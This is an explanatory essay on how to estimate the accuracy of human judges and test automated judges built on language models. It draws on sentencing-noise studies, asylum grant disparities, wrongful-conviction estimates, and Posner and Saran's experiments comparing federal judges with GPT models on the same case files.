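Spencer regards these estimates as upper limits, mainly because judges and juries can make the same mistakes. They hear the same witnesses, and a convincing liar may fool both. Suppose both are wrong for this reason in 10 of 100 cases, and their errors are independent in the other 90. If they agree in 80 cases overall, the formula gives an accuracy of 89%. But 10 of those agreements are shared mistakes. They agree in 70 of the other 90 cases, which implies that each is right in about 87% of those 90, so the accuracy of each across all 100 cases is about 79%.

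Spencer makes the same point with his own data. If judges and juries agreed 6.5 percentage points more often than they would with independent errors, the estimate for the newer trials falls from 87% to 82%. If they agreed 11.5 points more often, it falls to 78%. We can't tell from the agreement rate alone how large the extra agreement is.

Spencer used a more elaborate model, which included ratings of the strength of the evidence, to separate wrongful convictions from wrongful acquittals. He estimated that juries convicted 25% of defendants who were not guilty and acquitted 14% of those who were guilty. Judges would have convicted 37% of the not guilty and acquitted only 2% of the guilty. He estimated overall accuracy at 83% for juries and 88% for judges. These estimates have standard errors of up to nine percentage points, and Spencer says they justify nothing beyond further studies. But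 they illustrate how two decision-makers with similar overall accuracy can expose defendants to very different risks.

Agreement also can't show which of two deciders is better. If an automated judge and a human judge agree in 80% of cases and their errors are independent, the human could be right 95% of the time and the machine 83%, or the other way round. Adding a third decider can help. For two deciders with accuracies p and q and independent errors,

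2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

Suppose two judges agree with each other in 80% of cases, and the machine agrees with each of them in 84%. Solving the three equations gives an accuracy of about 89% for each judge and 94% for the machine. But a machine that learned from past judgments may have picked up mistakes the judges share. It would then agree with them more often when all three were wrong, and those agreements would raise its calculated accuracy.

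Researchers have used related methods to identify the correct verdict in a single case. *Estimating Juror Accuracy, Juror Ability, and the Relationship Between Them* (2011) reports the verdicts that 1,318 adults eligible for jury service gave in five short written cases. Its statistical model consistently picked out the verdicts that fitted the judge's instructions on the law. Five cases are too few to show that the method would work on a court's ordinary caseload.

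### Trusting a majority

Hasday's argument from process rests on the Condorcet jury theorem, which applies to a group voting on a question with two possible answers. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent, a majority vote is more accurate than a single member's vote, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

If three judges are each right 70% of the time, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. A majority of five such judges is right 83.7% of the time, and a majority of eleven 92.2%. The theorem also implies that a majority is less accurate than a single judge when each judge is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time.

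Hasday proposes an automated judge that predicts how each judge on a court would rule and adopts the predicted majority ruling. He sets four conditions: the decision must have two possible outcomes, the judges must be equally qualified, they must decide independently, and each must be equally likely to get the case. He thinks a ruling on a motion to dismiss a claim in a US federal trial court meets all four.

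Even then, the designer has to decide how to combine uncertain predictions. In Hasday's example, judges A and B each have a two-in-three chance of granting a motion, and judge C is certain to deny it. If the system counts each judge's more likely vote, it grants the motion by two to one. But a randomly chosen judge would deny it with probability 5/9. If A and B decide independently, a vote of all three judges would also deny it with probability 5/9, because A and B would both have to grant it for the motion to succeed, and the chance of that is 4/9. Hasday prefers using these overall probabilities, at least in theory, but he warns that this may give too much weight to the most predictable judges.

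Independence is the harder condition to meet. The theorem requires more than each judge deciding alone, which Hasday considers sufficient, because judges who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake. Suppose one case in five contains a misleading document that fools every judge. To be right 70% of the time overall, each judge must be right in 87.5% of the other cases. A majority of three would then be right 76.6% of the time, instead of 78.4% if their mistakes were independent, and adding more judges could never raise the figure above 80%. For the same reason, running one language model many times and taking the majority reduces noise but leaves any mistake that most of the runs share.

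The judges' independence could also weaken over time. Hasday says that the US federal sentencing guidelines, which drew on judges' past sentences, now influence the sentences judges give, so nobody can observe what judges would have chosen without them. If judges saw an automated judge's rulings every day, their own decisions might drift towards its predictions. Later agreement between the judges and the machine would then be weaker evidence that the machine was right.

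### How many judges a system is worth

An automated judge can be compared with a court's majority by testing how often each agrees with another individual judge. Rater equivalence expresses the result as the number of human judges whose combined view performs as well as the machine. Testers give the same cases to a group of judges and hide one judge's decisions. They check how often another judge agrees with the hidden decisions, then how often a majority of three does, and so on. They repeat this with each judge's decisions hidden in turn, then see where the machine's rate of agreement falls among the results.

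The figures below assume that every judge is right 80% of the time and that their errors are independent.

| Compared with the hidden judge | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One judge | 68% |
| Majority of three judges | 74% |
| Majority of five judges | 77% |
| A decider who is always right | 80% |

A machine that agrees with the hidden judge in 74% of cases performs as well as three judges together. That result is better than it may look, because the hidden judge makes mistakes too, and even a perfect decider would score only 80%.

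*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a related test of whether a model is a good enough substitute for one human rater. Testers leave out one rater at a time and compare both that person and the model with the remaining raters. They calculate how often the model matches the remaining raters at least as well as the person does, and how often the person matches them at least as well as the model does. The model wins if its figure is significantly higher than the person's figure minus a fixed allowance, and it passes if it wins against at least half the raters. The test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. Calderon and colleagues applied it to ten datasets, on tasks such as judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews and scoring images of skin lesions. Commercial models such as GPT-4o, now long out of date, passed the test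 on eight of them.

The allowance reflects the extra cost of human raters. It acts as a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall against humans that still counts as "at least as well". If the allowance is large, a model can pass even if it is somewhat worse than every human rater, so a court would need to justify the size of the allowance before the test.

Both methods score a machine by how closely its decisions match those of human judges. Suppose a court's judges wrongly believe that a contract for services must be in writing. A machine that makes the same mistake will score better than one that applies the law correctly. Rater equivalence can therefore show that a machine decides cases much as the existing judges do, but not that those decisions are right.

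### What blind expert panels can settle

Experts from outside the court may not share its habits, so a panel of them could catch mistakes those habits cause. As in Volokh's test, the experts should not know which decisions came from a machine. They can assess the reasons as well as the result, and combining several opinions reduces the effect of one expert's quirks. Blinding may fail if the machine has a recognisable style, but testers can check this by asking the experts to guess who wrote each decision.

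The way experts are asked for their opinions can greatly affect the results. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model produce legal work at three levels of quality for 30 tasks, such as drafting arguments against a brief. They created the levels by varying the instructions, with advice from a lawyer with over 30 years' experience. Practising lawyers then either scored each piece against a list of criteria or chose the better of two pieces. For each task, the researchers measured how well the resulting ranking matched the intended order, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Rankings based on comparisons averaged 0.91, and those based on scores averaged 0.15. The comparisons also took less than half the time.

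A single comparison was much less reliable, favouring the better piece only about two-thirds of the time, so a panel needs several opinions on each pair. The tasks were lawyers' work rather than judgments, and the researchers had defined the correct order themselves. Yang and colleagues also warn that raters can agree closely because they all respond to the same superficial features. A panel that only compares two decisions will still prefer one when both are wrong.

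Hasday has two objections to using a panel to judge how persuasive opinions are. One is that persuasive opinions can be wrong and unpersuasive ones right. Suppose a reader is sure that a father with a pushchair hasn't broken a ban on vehicles. A brilliant opinion against him might persuade her that the case is close, but she would still think it wrongly decided. A one-line opinion in his favour wouldn't move her at all, yet she would consider it right. Testers could reduce this problem by having the experts decide each case from the file before they read any opinions. His other objection is that people often disagree about who the experts are. Lawyers for tenants and for landlords could each nominate half of a panel on housing cases, but the panel might then split more often.

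Panels also can't recover facts that the file doesn't contain. Ten experts reading the freelancer's emails can't tell any better than a judge when she delivered the handbook. Testing a machine's fact-finding therefore requires some cases where the truth came out some other way. Hasday suggests using transcripts of trials in which later evidence, such as a DNA test, confirmed or contradicted the original finding. Such cases are rare and atypical, so they can supplement a panel but not replace it.

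Disputed questions of law also make it hard to tell whether a judgment was right. If nine experts split five to four, treating the majority's view as correct would count a decision that four of them would have made as an error. Leaving out every case on which they disagree would make the test too easy. A compromise is to count a decision as an error only if nearly all the experts reject it, and to report the divided cases separately. But the machine might then favour businesses over consumers in every divided case without any recorded errors. Testers could detect this by comparing how often the machine and human judges find for businesses in those cases, although a difference would not prove which was right.

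## How reliable human judges are

Judges disagree about cases much as experts do, but nobody has measured their overall error rate. Researchers have given many judges the same file, compared judges who receive similar cases at random, counted convictions that turned out to be wrong, and tested whether irrelevant details sway decisions. Giving judges the same file produces the clearest numbers because it measures noise, the variation among their decisions, which doesn't require knowing the right answer.

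### The same file, many judges

In 1974, 50 federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont tested their own sentencing. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) describes how they received five presentence reports a week for six weeks, each setting out a crime and the offender's background as a probation officer would. Twenty of the 30 reports came from real cases, with names and dates changed, and resembled the courts' usual cases. Five of those 20 show the range of sentences.

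| Offence | Most severe | Median | Most lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 20 years' prison, $65,000 fine | 10 years' prison, $50,000 fine | 3 years' prison |
| Bank robbery | 18 years' prison, $5,000 fine | 10 years' prison | 5 years' prison |
| Possession of narcotics | 2 years' prison | 1 year's prison | 1 year's probation |
| Transporting stolen securities | 3 years' prison | 3 years' probation | 1 year's probation |
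| Securities fraud | 2 years' prison, $2,500 fine | 2 years' probation and a fine | $2,500 fine |

All the judges chose prison in four of the 20 cases. In the other 16, they disagreed about whether to imprison the offender. Even without the five harshest and five most lenient sentences in each case, the remaining judges were still split on prison in 12 cases, so a few unusual judges don't explain the disagreement.

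Partridge and Eldridge found only a few judges who were consistently harsh or consistently lenient. Almost all were relatively severe in some cases and relatively lenient in others, and the researchers could find no pattern. Long-serving judges disagreed as much as newer ones. A court could therefore replace its harshest judges and still have most of the disagreement.

The judges knew that no real person would serve these sentences, and a few of the sentences were unlawful, which suggests that the judges took less care than usual. Partridge and Eldridge thought this exaggerated the disagreement only slightly, because experienced judges sentencing familiar kinds of crime disagreed about as much as the whole group. Using identical files probably reduced the disagreement, since in real cases different probation officers may describe similar offenders differently. Parole narrowed the gaps in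 time served. In the extortion case, the offender could have sought parole after one year under the most lenient sentence and after six years and eight months under the harshest.

A national study followed five years later. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, surveyed 264 federal judges and analysed the sentences that 208 of them gave to 16 invented offenders, eight of them bank robbers and eight fraudsters. The judges learned seven facts about each case, such as the offender's age, criminal record and plea. The study is now best known from *Noise*, a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Kahneman's essay based on the book, *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* (2021), reports that the average prison term was seven years and that two randomly chosen judges differed by more than 3.5 years on average. The host of a University of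 Chicago podcast about the book said the judges had agreed unanimously on prison in only three of the 16 cases.

Clancy and colleagues also worked out where the variation in prison terms came from. Differences between the cases accounted for 45% of the variance (the average squared distance from the overall mean), and differences in judges' general severity accounted for 21%. Another 22.8% came from differences the researchers could identify in how judges reacted to particular facts. For example, some judges saw a much bigger difference between robbery and fraud than others did. Together, the two kinds of difference between judges accounted for about 44% of the variance, so the identity of the judge mattered almost as much as the facts of the case.

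Those percentages depend on the study's design. The invented offenders had either no record or four convictions, and had taken either less than $1,000 or more than $100,000. Such extreme contrasts make the facts look more influential than they would be in a real court, where cases are more alike. On the other hand, the judges had only seven facts about each case, and Clancy and colleagues accept that they might have disagreed less if they had known more. The law has also changed since. Congress responded to unequal sentences with guidelines that took effect in 1987 and confined federal judges to narrow ranges, although the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005.

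*Noise in judicial decision‐making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) avoids the problems of short case descriptions and careless answers by studying a Polish exam. In it, 232 candidates for judicial posts had six and a half hours to sentence one offender from a court file of more than 100 pages. They had to justify the sentence at length, and their careers depended on the result. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, where Uhl is a doctoral student, 54% imposed a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. For the same theft, some would have imposed a fine equal to the price of six Big Macs and others four months in prison.

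Given these shares, two randomly chosen candidates would pick the same type of sentence only about 39% of the time. An automated judge that matched a candidate's choice 39% of the time would agree with candidates as often as they agree with each other. The candidates disagreed this often even though the file was detailed and they had a strong incentive to read it. However, the study covers a single file, and its participants were at the start of their careers, so established judges might agree more.

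### Real cases assigned at random

Real cases differ, which makes it hard to tell whether a judge is unusual or merely hears unusual cases. But if a clerk randomly assigns a large number of similar applications, each judge should receive about the same mix of strong and weak ones. A large gap between two judges' results must then come mainly from the judges.

*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) applied this reasoning to American asylum cases. Its data included 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges over four and a half years. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Half the Miami judges had grant rates for Colombians that differed from the court's average by more than 50% of that average. If the average were 40%, those judges would have granted fewer than 20% or more than 60% of the applications.

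If the judges received the same mix of cases and every case had a right answer, the two extreme rates also imply a minimum amount of error, which can be calculated without knowing which applicants deserved asylum. Suppose 40% of the Colombian applicants did. The strict judge must have wrongly refused at least 35 in every 100 applicants, and the generous judge must have wrongly accepted at least 48. A different assumption changes the split, but the two figures always add up to at least 83, so on average these two judges were wrong in at least 41.5% of their Colombian cases.

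The calculation can't show that judges with equal rates are accurate, because two judges who each grant half their applications could disagree about every applicant. The Miami pair also had the most extreme grant rates in their court, and asylum cases often depend on whether the judge believes a story nobody can check. Judges who decide claims on invoices and contracts may disagree much less.

Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that results also varied with the quality of the applicant's legal representation, the judge's gender and the judge's previous work. Better representation may have improved the evidence, but the judge's gender has no bearing on whether an applicant deserves asylum. Sagun, Şirin and Chen later used machine learning to predict how asylum cases would end in *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, and worried that early predictability might violate ideas of justice.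 Outcomes can be predictable for a fair reason, since some countries are much more dangerous than others, but it is a problem if the prediction depends on which judge has the case.

### Convictions that turned out to be wrong

Later evidence sometimes shows that a court convicted an innocent person. *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) covers the 7,482 people whom American courts sentenced to death between 1973 and 2004. The study uses death sentences because lawyers and courts examine these cases far more closely than others. By the end of 2004, 117 people, or 1.6%, had been exonerated.

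That percentage underestimates wrongful convictions. Some prisoners had only just arrived on death row. Many others had been resentenced to life, after which the search for errors largely stopped and the rate of exoneration fell to about an eighth of its previous level. Gross and colleagues estimated what share of prisoners would be exonerated if all of them stayed on death row. They used a method from medical research that calculates the chance of exoneration at each stage for prisoners still on death row, then combines those chances. Suppose 2 of 100 prisoners are exonerated in the first year and 50 others leave with life sentences. If 1 of the remaining 48 is exonerated in the second year, the simple total is 3%, but the combined chance is 1 − (98/100 × 47/48), or about 4%.

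With the real data, the estimate was 4.1% after 21.4 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2%. The method assumes that prisoners who leave death row are as likely to be innocent as those who stay. Gross and colleagues think courts hesitate to execute someone who may not be guilty, so executed prisoners are less likely to be innocent than those who stay on death row, and prisoners resentenced to life are more likely to be. Nearly three times as many prisoners were resentenced to life as were executed, so the researchers consider 4.1% a conservative estimate.

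Other groups of cases give different rates of wrongful conviction. In Virginia, a forensic analyst named Mary Jane Burton and her colleagues attached swabs and scraps of stained clothing to case files between 1973 and 1987, as Gross (2017) recounts in *Comment*. Researchers tested this material for DNA decades later. The National Institute of Justice reports that the tests excluded the convicted person and supported exoneration in 33 of 422 sexual assault convictions. That is 8% of all the convictions, and 15% of the 227 in which the tests could determine whether the DNA was the convicted person's. A later analysis of murder and sexual assault cases put the rate of wrongful convictions at 11.6%, according to the Office of Justice Programs. Police today would test much of this evidence before a trial, so these rates may not apply to current cases.

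In an anonymous survey of nearly 3,000 people entering Pennsylvania's state prisons, 6% said they had been wrongly convicted, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Wrongful Convictions Reported for 6 Percent of Crimes*. The share ranged from 2% for drink-driving to 40% for rape. Some may have lied or misunderstood the law, and the study's lead researcher, Charles Loeffler, treats 6% as an upper limit. According to the Office of Justice Programs' *Wrongful Convictions*, researchers usually estimate that under 5% of all convictions are wrongful.

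A wrongful conviction rate is the share of convicted people who are innocent, so even an exact figure would not be an error rate for judges. That share can be small even if a court convicts many of the innocent defendants it tries. If 900 of 1,000 defendants are guilty, and a court convicts 820 of them and 35 of the 100 innocent defendants, only 4.1% of its convictions are wrong. But it has convicted 35% of the innocent defendants and acquitted 80 guilty ones, so 11.5% of all its verdicts are wrong. A wrongful conviction rate of 4% is therefore compatible with Spencer's estimate that about one jury verdict in eight was wrong.

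Judges also didn't make most of these decisions alone. Juries reached nearly all the verdicts in the death penalty cases, and about 95% of American felony convictions follow a guilty plea negotiated with the prosecution. Some errors come from the evidence. If a witness lies convincingly in a written statement, an automated judge reading it may convict the same innocent person. An automated judge would reduce wrongful convictions only where the evidence gave a reason for doubt that the human decision-makers missed.

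### Why few reversals do not prove accuracy

Reversals on appeal are an incomplete count of a judge's mistakes, because a mistake is counted only if the losing party appeals and the higher court both notices the error and is willing to correct it. Suppose a court gets 120 of 1,000 cases wrong, 12 of the 120 losing parties appeal, and six of them succeed. The higher court reverses 0.6% of the decisions, although 12% were wrong.

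Criminal appeals seldom test whether the defendant committed the crime. *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse* explains that American appeals generally address procedural errors, usually uphold the conviction and rarely exonerate anyone. Exonerations tend to come later, for example when compelling new evidence emerges. Gross and colleagues add that few convictions based on guilty pleas receive any review. Higher courts also tend to defer to trial judges on facts and matters of discretion, so they may uphold decisions they would not have made themselves.

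A reversal rate depends strongly on how much effort goes into looking for mistakes. Death sentences get more scrutiny than most, and Gross and colleagues report that if the pattern for those imposed from 1973 to 1995 continues, courts will overturn the judgment in more than two-thirds of cases. Many of these defendants won because of a procedural error or a flaw in the sentence, so the figure doesn't mean that two-thirds were innocent.

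The same fault can make a whole legal system look almost perfect. In 2006, Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court cited an error rate of 0.027% for American criminal convictions. Gross and colleagues explain that the calculation divided known exonerations, nearly all for murder or rape, by all felony convictions, including those for car theft and tax evasion. Hardly anyone had checked whether people convicted of crimes like car theft were innocent.

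Reversals can also be wrong, and they depend on who hears the appeal. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found large differences between judges within federal appeal courts as well as within immigration courts. To compare an automated judge with human judges by counting reversals, a court would need to send both sets of decisions to the same appeal judges without revealing which were which. Otherwise, losing parties might appeal the automated judge's decisions more often, or appeal judges might defer to them less, and the reversal counts would partly reflect these differences.

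### Irrelevant influences

Experiments can test whether irrelevant information affects judges' decisions. *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), by Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich, reports how 167 US federal magistrate judges responded to written problems. One problem asked how much compensation to award a man badly injured by a truck with faulty brakes. Half the judges first had to rule on the defendant's argument that the claim was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it. The injuries were severe enough to make that argument hopeless, but the judges who considered it awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among the others.

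Psychologists call this effect anchoring. A number that someone has just seen pulls their own estimate towards it, which can cause bias as well as noise. The judges were also overconfident. When the researchers asked how often appeal courts reversed them compared with their colleagues, nearly 88% placed themselves in the half reversed less often.

In later experiments, however, the same researchers found that judges could often disregard what a police search had uncovered when deciding whether the police had good enough grounds for the search. Engel (2022) surveys this kind of research in *Judicial Decision-Making* and asks whether judges are subject to the same psychological effects as other people. The experiments are better evidence that an influence exists than of how many real judgments it changes. In a real trial, for example, the injured man's lawyer would argue for a high figure,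 which might offset the low one.

The most famous finding about irrelevant influences comes from real decisions, but it is also one of the least secure. In 2011, Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso published an analysis of 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges who sat on parole boards. The judges took two food breaks a day. Prisoners' success rate started at about 65%, fell to nearly zero by the end of each session, and returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers suggested that repeated decisions wear judges down, so that they increasingly choose the easier option of refusing.

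That explanation holds only if the order of cases is unrelated to their merits. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard soon reported that it wasn't. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in each group. They won only 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. Success rates would therefore fall before a break even if the judges never got hungry or tired. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation.

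Scheduling could still explain part of the decline in favourable rulings. In a 2016 article, the psychologist Andreas Glöckner pointed out that favourable rulings took about seven minutes and refusals about five. If judges avoid starting a long case just before a break, the last cases of a session will mostly be short ones that end in refusal. Glöckner's simulations showed that such planning could produce a substantial decline even if hunger and fatigue had no effect. He concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect, but he did not show that there was none.

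The legal scholar Konstantin Chatziathanasiou warned in 2022 against using the "hungry judge" study to argue for AI in law. Writers on automated decisions often cite it to answer worries about biased software. He objects that relying on weak evidence misdescribes the problem AI is supposed to solve, and that making courts look worse than they are damages trust in them. Even if the effect were real, a court could respond with more breaks or a different order of cases. The case for testing an automated judge doesn't need this study, because the evidence that judges disagree about identical files is much stronger.

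### What the human baseline lacks

Few courts measure the accuracy of their decisions. They usually know how many cases they closed and how long those cases took, but they seldom have a second judge decide a sample of the files without seeing the first result. Poland had held its exam for decades before Uhl realised that it had produced hundreds of independent sentences for the same offender. He also notes that a judge can be the harshest in the district without knowing it, because each judge assumes that the others sentence the same way.

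Even the studies that compared judges did not measure how consistently a single judge decides the same case. Partridge and Eldridge defined disparity as differences between judges, and Clancy and colleagues did not test whether a judge would give the same sentence again a few months later. An automated judge can decide the same file 100 times in an afternoon. If it reached a different decision in 4% of repeat runs, that rate would be hard to interpret without a comparable figure for people. Human consistency is harder to measure because people may remember the case when they see it again.

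The available figures also come overwhelmingly from criminal and asylum cases, many of them American and several decades old. None of them measures how often county court judges wrongly decide claims like the freelancer's. Someone promoting an automated judge for small claims could cite the asylum judges in Miami, and an opponent could cite the estimate that fewer than 5% of convictions are wrongful. The court couldn't determine from either figure whether a system with a 10% error rate was better or worse than its own judges.

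## Experiments that give the same case to judges and to models

Courts seldom know how accurate their judges are, but a researcher can still give judges and a model the same case file and compare their decisions. Neither gets harder cases than the other, and the researcher can change one detail at a time to see what affects the decision. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran did this twice, reusing materials that other scholars had written to test US federal judges. Both experiments supplied the facts, so the results concern how judges and models choose and apply the law, not how they find facts.

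### A war crimes appeal

One experiment used materials from *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), in which Spamann and Klöhn gave 31 federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The trial court had convicted a military leader of aiding war crimes by supporting an allied army. The only legal question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

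Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received an earlier appeal decision holding that such proof was unnecessary, which supported the conviction, and the others received one that required it, which supported reversal. Neither precedent was binding, though judges normally give such decisions some weight. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions. The defendant's character had a large effect, although it had no bearing on the legal question and law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more.

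In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. They ran the model 25 times on each of the four versions. They also had results from Spamann and Klöhn's later test of 91 law students. The table gives the share of each group that upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences Posner and Saran report.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
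|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Most of the difference between the judges and GPT-4o comes from the first row, where the law and sympathy favored opposite sides. Oddly, the judges upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction twice as often when the precedent favored him as when it didn't. Posner and Saran think the small sample may explain this. Each version had about eight judges, so one judge changing sides moves a figure by roughly 12 percentage points.

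Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o applied precedent competently, but the table supports only a weaker claim. When the precedent favoured reversal, GPT-4o still upheld the conviction in 76% of runs. If following the precedent counts as correct and both precedents get equal weight, GPT-4o scores 61%, the students 66% and the judges about 40%. A program that upheld every conviction would score 50%. Posner and Saran suspect GPT-4o leaned towards upholding convictions because appeal courts usually reject appeals and its training text reflected that.

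GPT-4o referred to the precedent in 99% of its written reasons, compared with 61% for the judges. Three judges wrote reasons that supported the opposite result to the one they had selected, a mistake GPT-4o never made. Spamann and Klöhn corrected those three votes in the data. When Posner and Saran later repeated all 100 GPT-4o runs with settings meant to reproduce the same output, 24 of the outcomes changed, although the overall pattern did not.

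They also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy, it discussed the defendant's remorse but dismissed it as irrelevant. When they asked for a "legal realist" approach in the version with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent against him, it upheld the conviction every time and added policy arguments for doing so. When they asked it to predict how many of 25 judges would uphold the conviction, it answered 17 or 18 in every version, although the real judges' rates ranged from 40% to 100%. The defendant's character affected the result only when the instructions told GPT-4o to act as a legal scholar reviewing the trial court's decision. A test of whether a system ignores irrelevant facts therefore has to use the exact instructions the court will use.

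Posner and Saran repeated the experiment 14 times with various models and temperature settings. In 12 of the repeats, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Eight repeats used models that could read every document in full. The defendant's character influenced the model's decisions in four of those eight, though in one of the four the effect was the opposite of its effect on the judges. GPT-4o had worked from summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment because the full documents were too long for it. Posner and Saran suggest that the defendant's character didn't influence GPT-4o because the summaries removed the cues about it. That can't be the whole explanation, because those cues were also in the agreed facts and the two sides' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

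### A car accident and a cap on damages

The other experiment used a dispute more typical of judges' work than an obscure point of international criminal law. It came from *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022). A woman suffered serious injuries as a passenger in a friend's car, and a court assessed her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would let her recover all of it, while Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. The 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

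Which state's law applied depended on where the court sat. Wyoming has a firm rule that courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a flexible standard, under which courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to mean the state where both people lived at the time of the accident. They created eight versions of the case by varying the state where the court sat, the state where the accident happened and which of the two people was more sympathetic, with two options for each. In every version, both people lived in the state where the accident did not happen.

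In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, 25 times on each version. It chose the designated law in all 200 runs. The judges did so in 32 of 61 cases, or 52%. The table combines the versions that differed only in who was sympathetic, since that made no significant difference to either the judges or GPT-5.

| Court | Accident in | Designated law | Judges who chose it | GPT-5 runs that chose it |
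|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska (no cap) | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas (cap) | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

The judges did worse when the designated law would have cut the woman's damages. They chose that law in nine of 28 such cases, compared with 23 of the 33 cases in which it would have given her the full amount. The cap was applied by 31% of the judges, although the designated law required it in 46% of their cases. Always picking Nebraska would have been correct in 54% of the cases, slightly more often than the judges were.

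Posner and Saran call this reluctance cap aversion. They describe it as a moral view that injured people deserve full compensation, which differs from sympathy because it applies to unlikeable victims too. It fits a wider pattern, since 14 state supreme courts have struck down such caps. This experiment's evidence for it is only suggestive, because the differences between the versions were not statistically significant. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, a summary of their work posted by Lutzi (2023), Klerman and Spamann report some bias towards the injured party under both the rule and the standard. They also note that judges in the South Dakota versions often applied the place-of-accident rule.

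Ordinary mistakes explain part of the result too. Of the 26 judges in the South Dakota versions who departed from the designated law, 14 wrote that the two people lived in different states. The driver had moved by the time of the lawsuit, but the legal test is where they lived when the accident happened. GPT-4o, which Posner and Saran had tested earlier, made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong decisions. In seven of the 21, it also cited Nebraska's lack of a cap as a reason for choosing Nebraska law.

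Posner and Saran then gave the case to other models.

| Decision-maker | Followed the designated law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout, GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The two newest models, which both work through a problem in writing before they answer, scored best. Developers have since released stronger models. None of the models tested favoured the more sympathetic person, but both Llama models avoided the cap in the way the judges did.

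A perfect score may reflect contamination, meaning that the case or its answer was in the model's training data. Posner and Saran could check for this because the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, after the judges had taken part. GPT-5 nevertheless answered that Kansas had a cap, as the file stated. It also couldn't continue the text of the 2019 ruling from its opening or name the study that the materials came from. These results make copying unlikely, though a model can be influenced by text it can't recite.

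### How far 200 perfect runs can be trusted

The judges' 52% comes from 61 people who each decided once. The usual formula for the margin of error gives

1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / 61) ≈ 0.125

or roughly 12 points either side, so the rate for all similar judges on this file could plausibly lie anywhere between 40% and 65%. For Wyoming alone, where the rule was clear, ten of 13 judges followed it, and the plausible range runs from about 50% to 92%. Even the top of these ranges is below GPT-5's score. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 followed the designated law more often than judges would have done on these materials, under the same time limit and without their clerks.

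GPT-5 made no errors in 200 runs, which were 25 runs on each of eight versions of one case. If these had been 200 independent cases, its true error rate would probably be below 1.5%. But even if the eight versions counted as eight independent cases, an error rate as high as 31% would remain plausible, since a system with that rate has about a 5% chance of getting all eight right. And the versions are not independent, because they all ask the same legal question.

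Suppose a model answers 80% of a court's legal questions correctly on every run and the other 20% incorrectly on every run. If a tester picks one question at random and runs it 200 times, there is an 80% chance that the model gets a perfect score and a 20% chance that it gets zero. Running that question more times would not improve the estimate of the model's overall accuracy. GPT-4.1 behaved like this. It always chose the law of the state where the two people lived, whichever court heard the case, so it scored 100% under the South Dakota standard and 0% under the Wyoming rule. An experiment set only in South Dakota would have made it look as good as GPT-5.

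Posner and Saran accept this point. They compare repeated runs to asking one person the same question many times, and say they aim to measure a model's average response rather than simulate 200 judges. The limitation applies to the judges as well. The federal judges' 52% comes from one dispute about which state's law to apply, and a different dispute might have produced 90%.

Testing several companies' models helps only a little, because they may share tendencies. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that people disagreed with each other much more than models did, even models from different families. To estimate how often a system goes wrong in a court's ordinary work, a tester needs many different cases, with perhaps a few runs on each.

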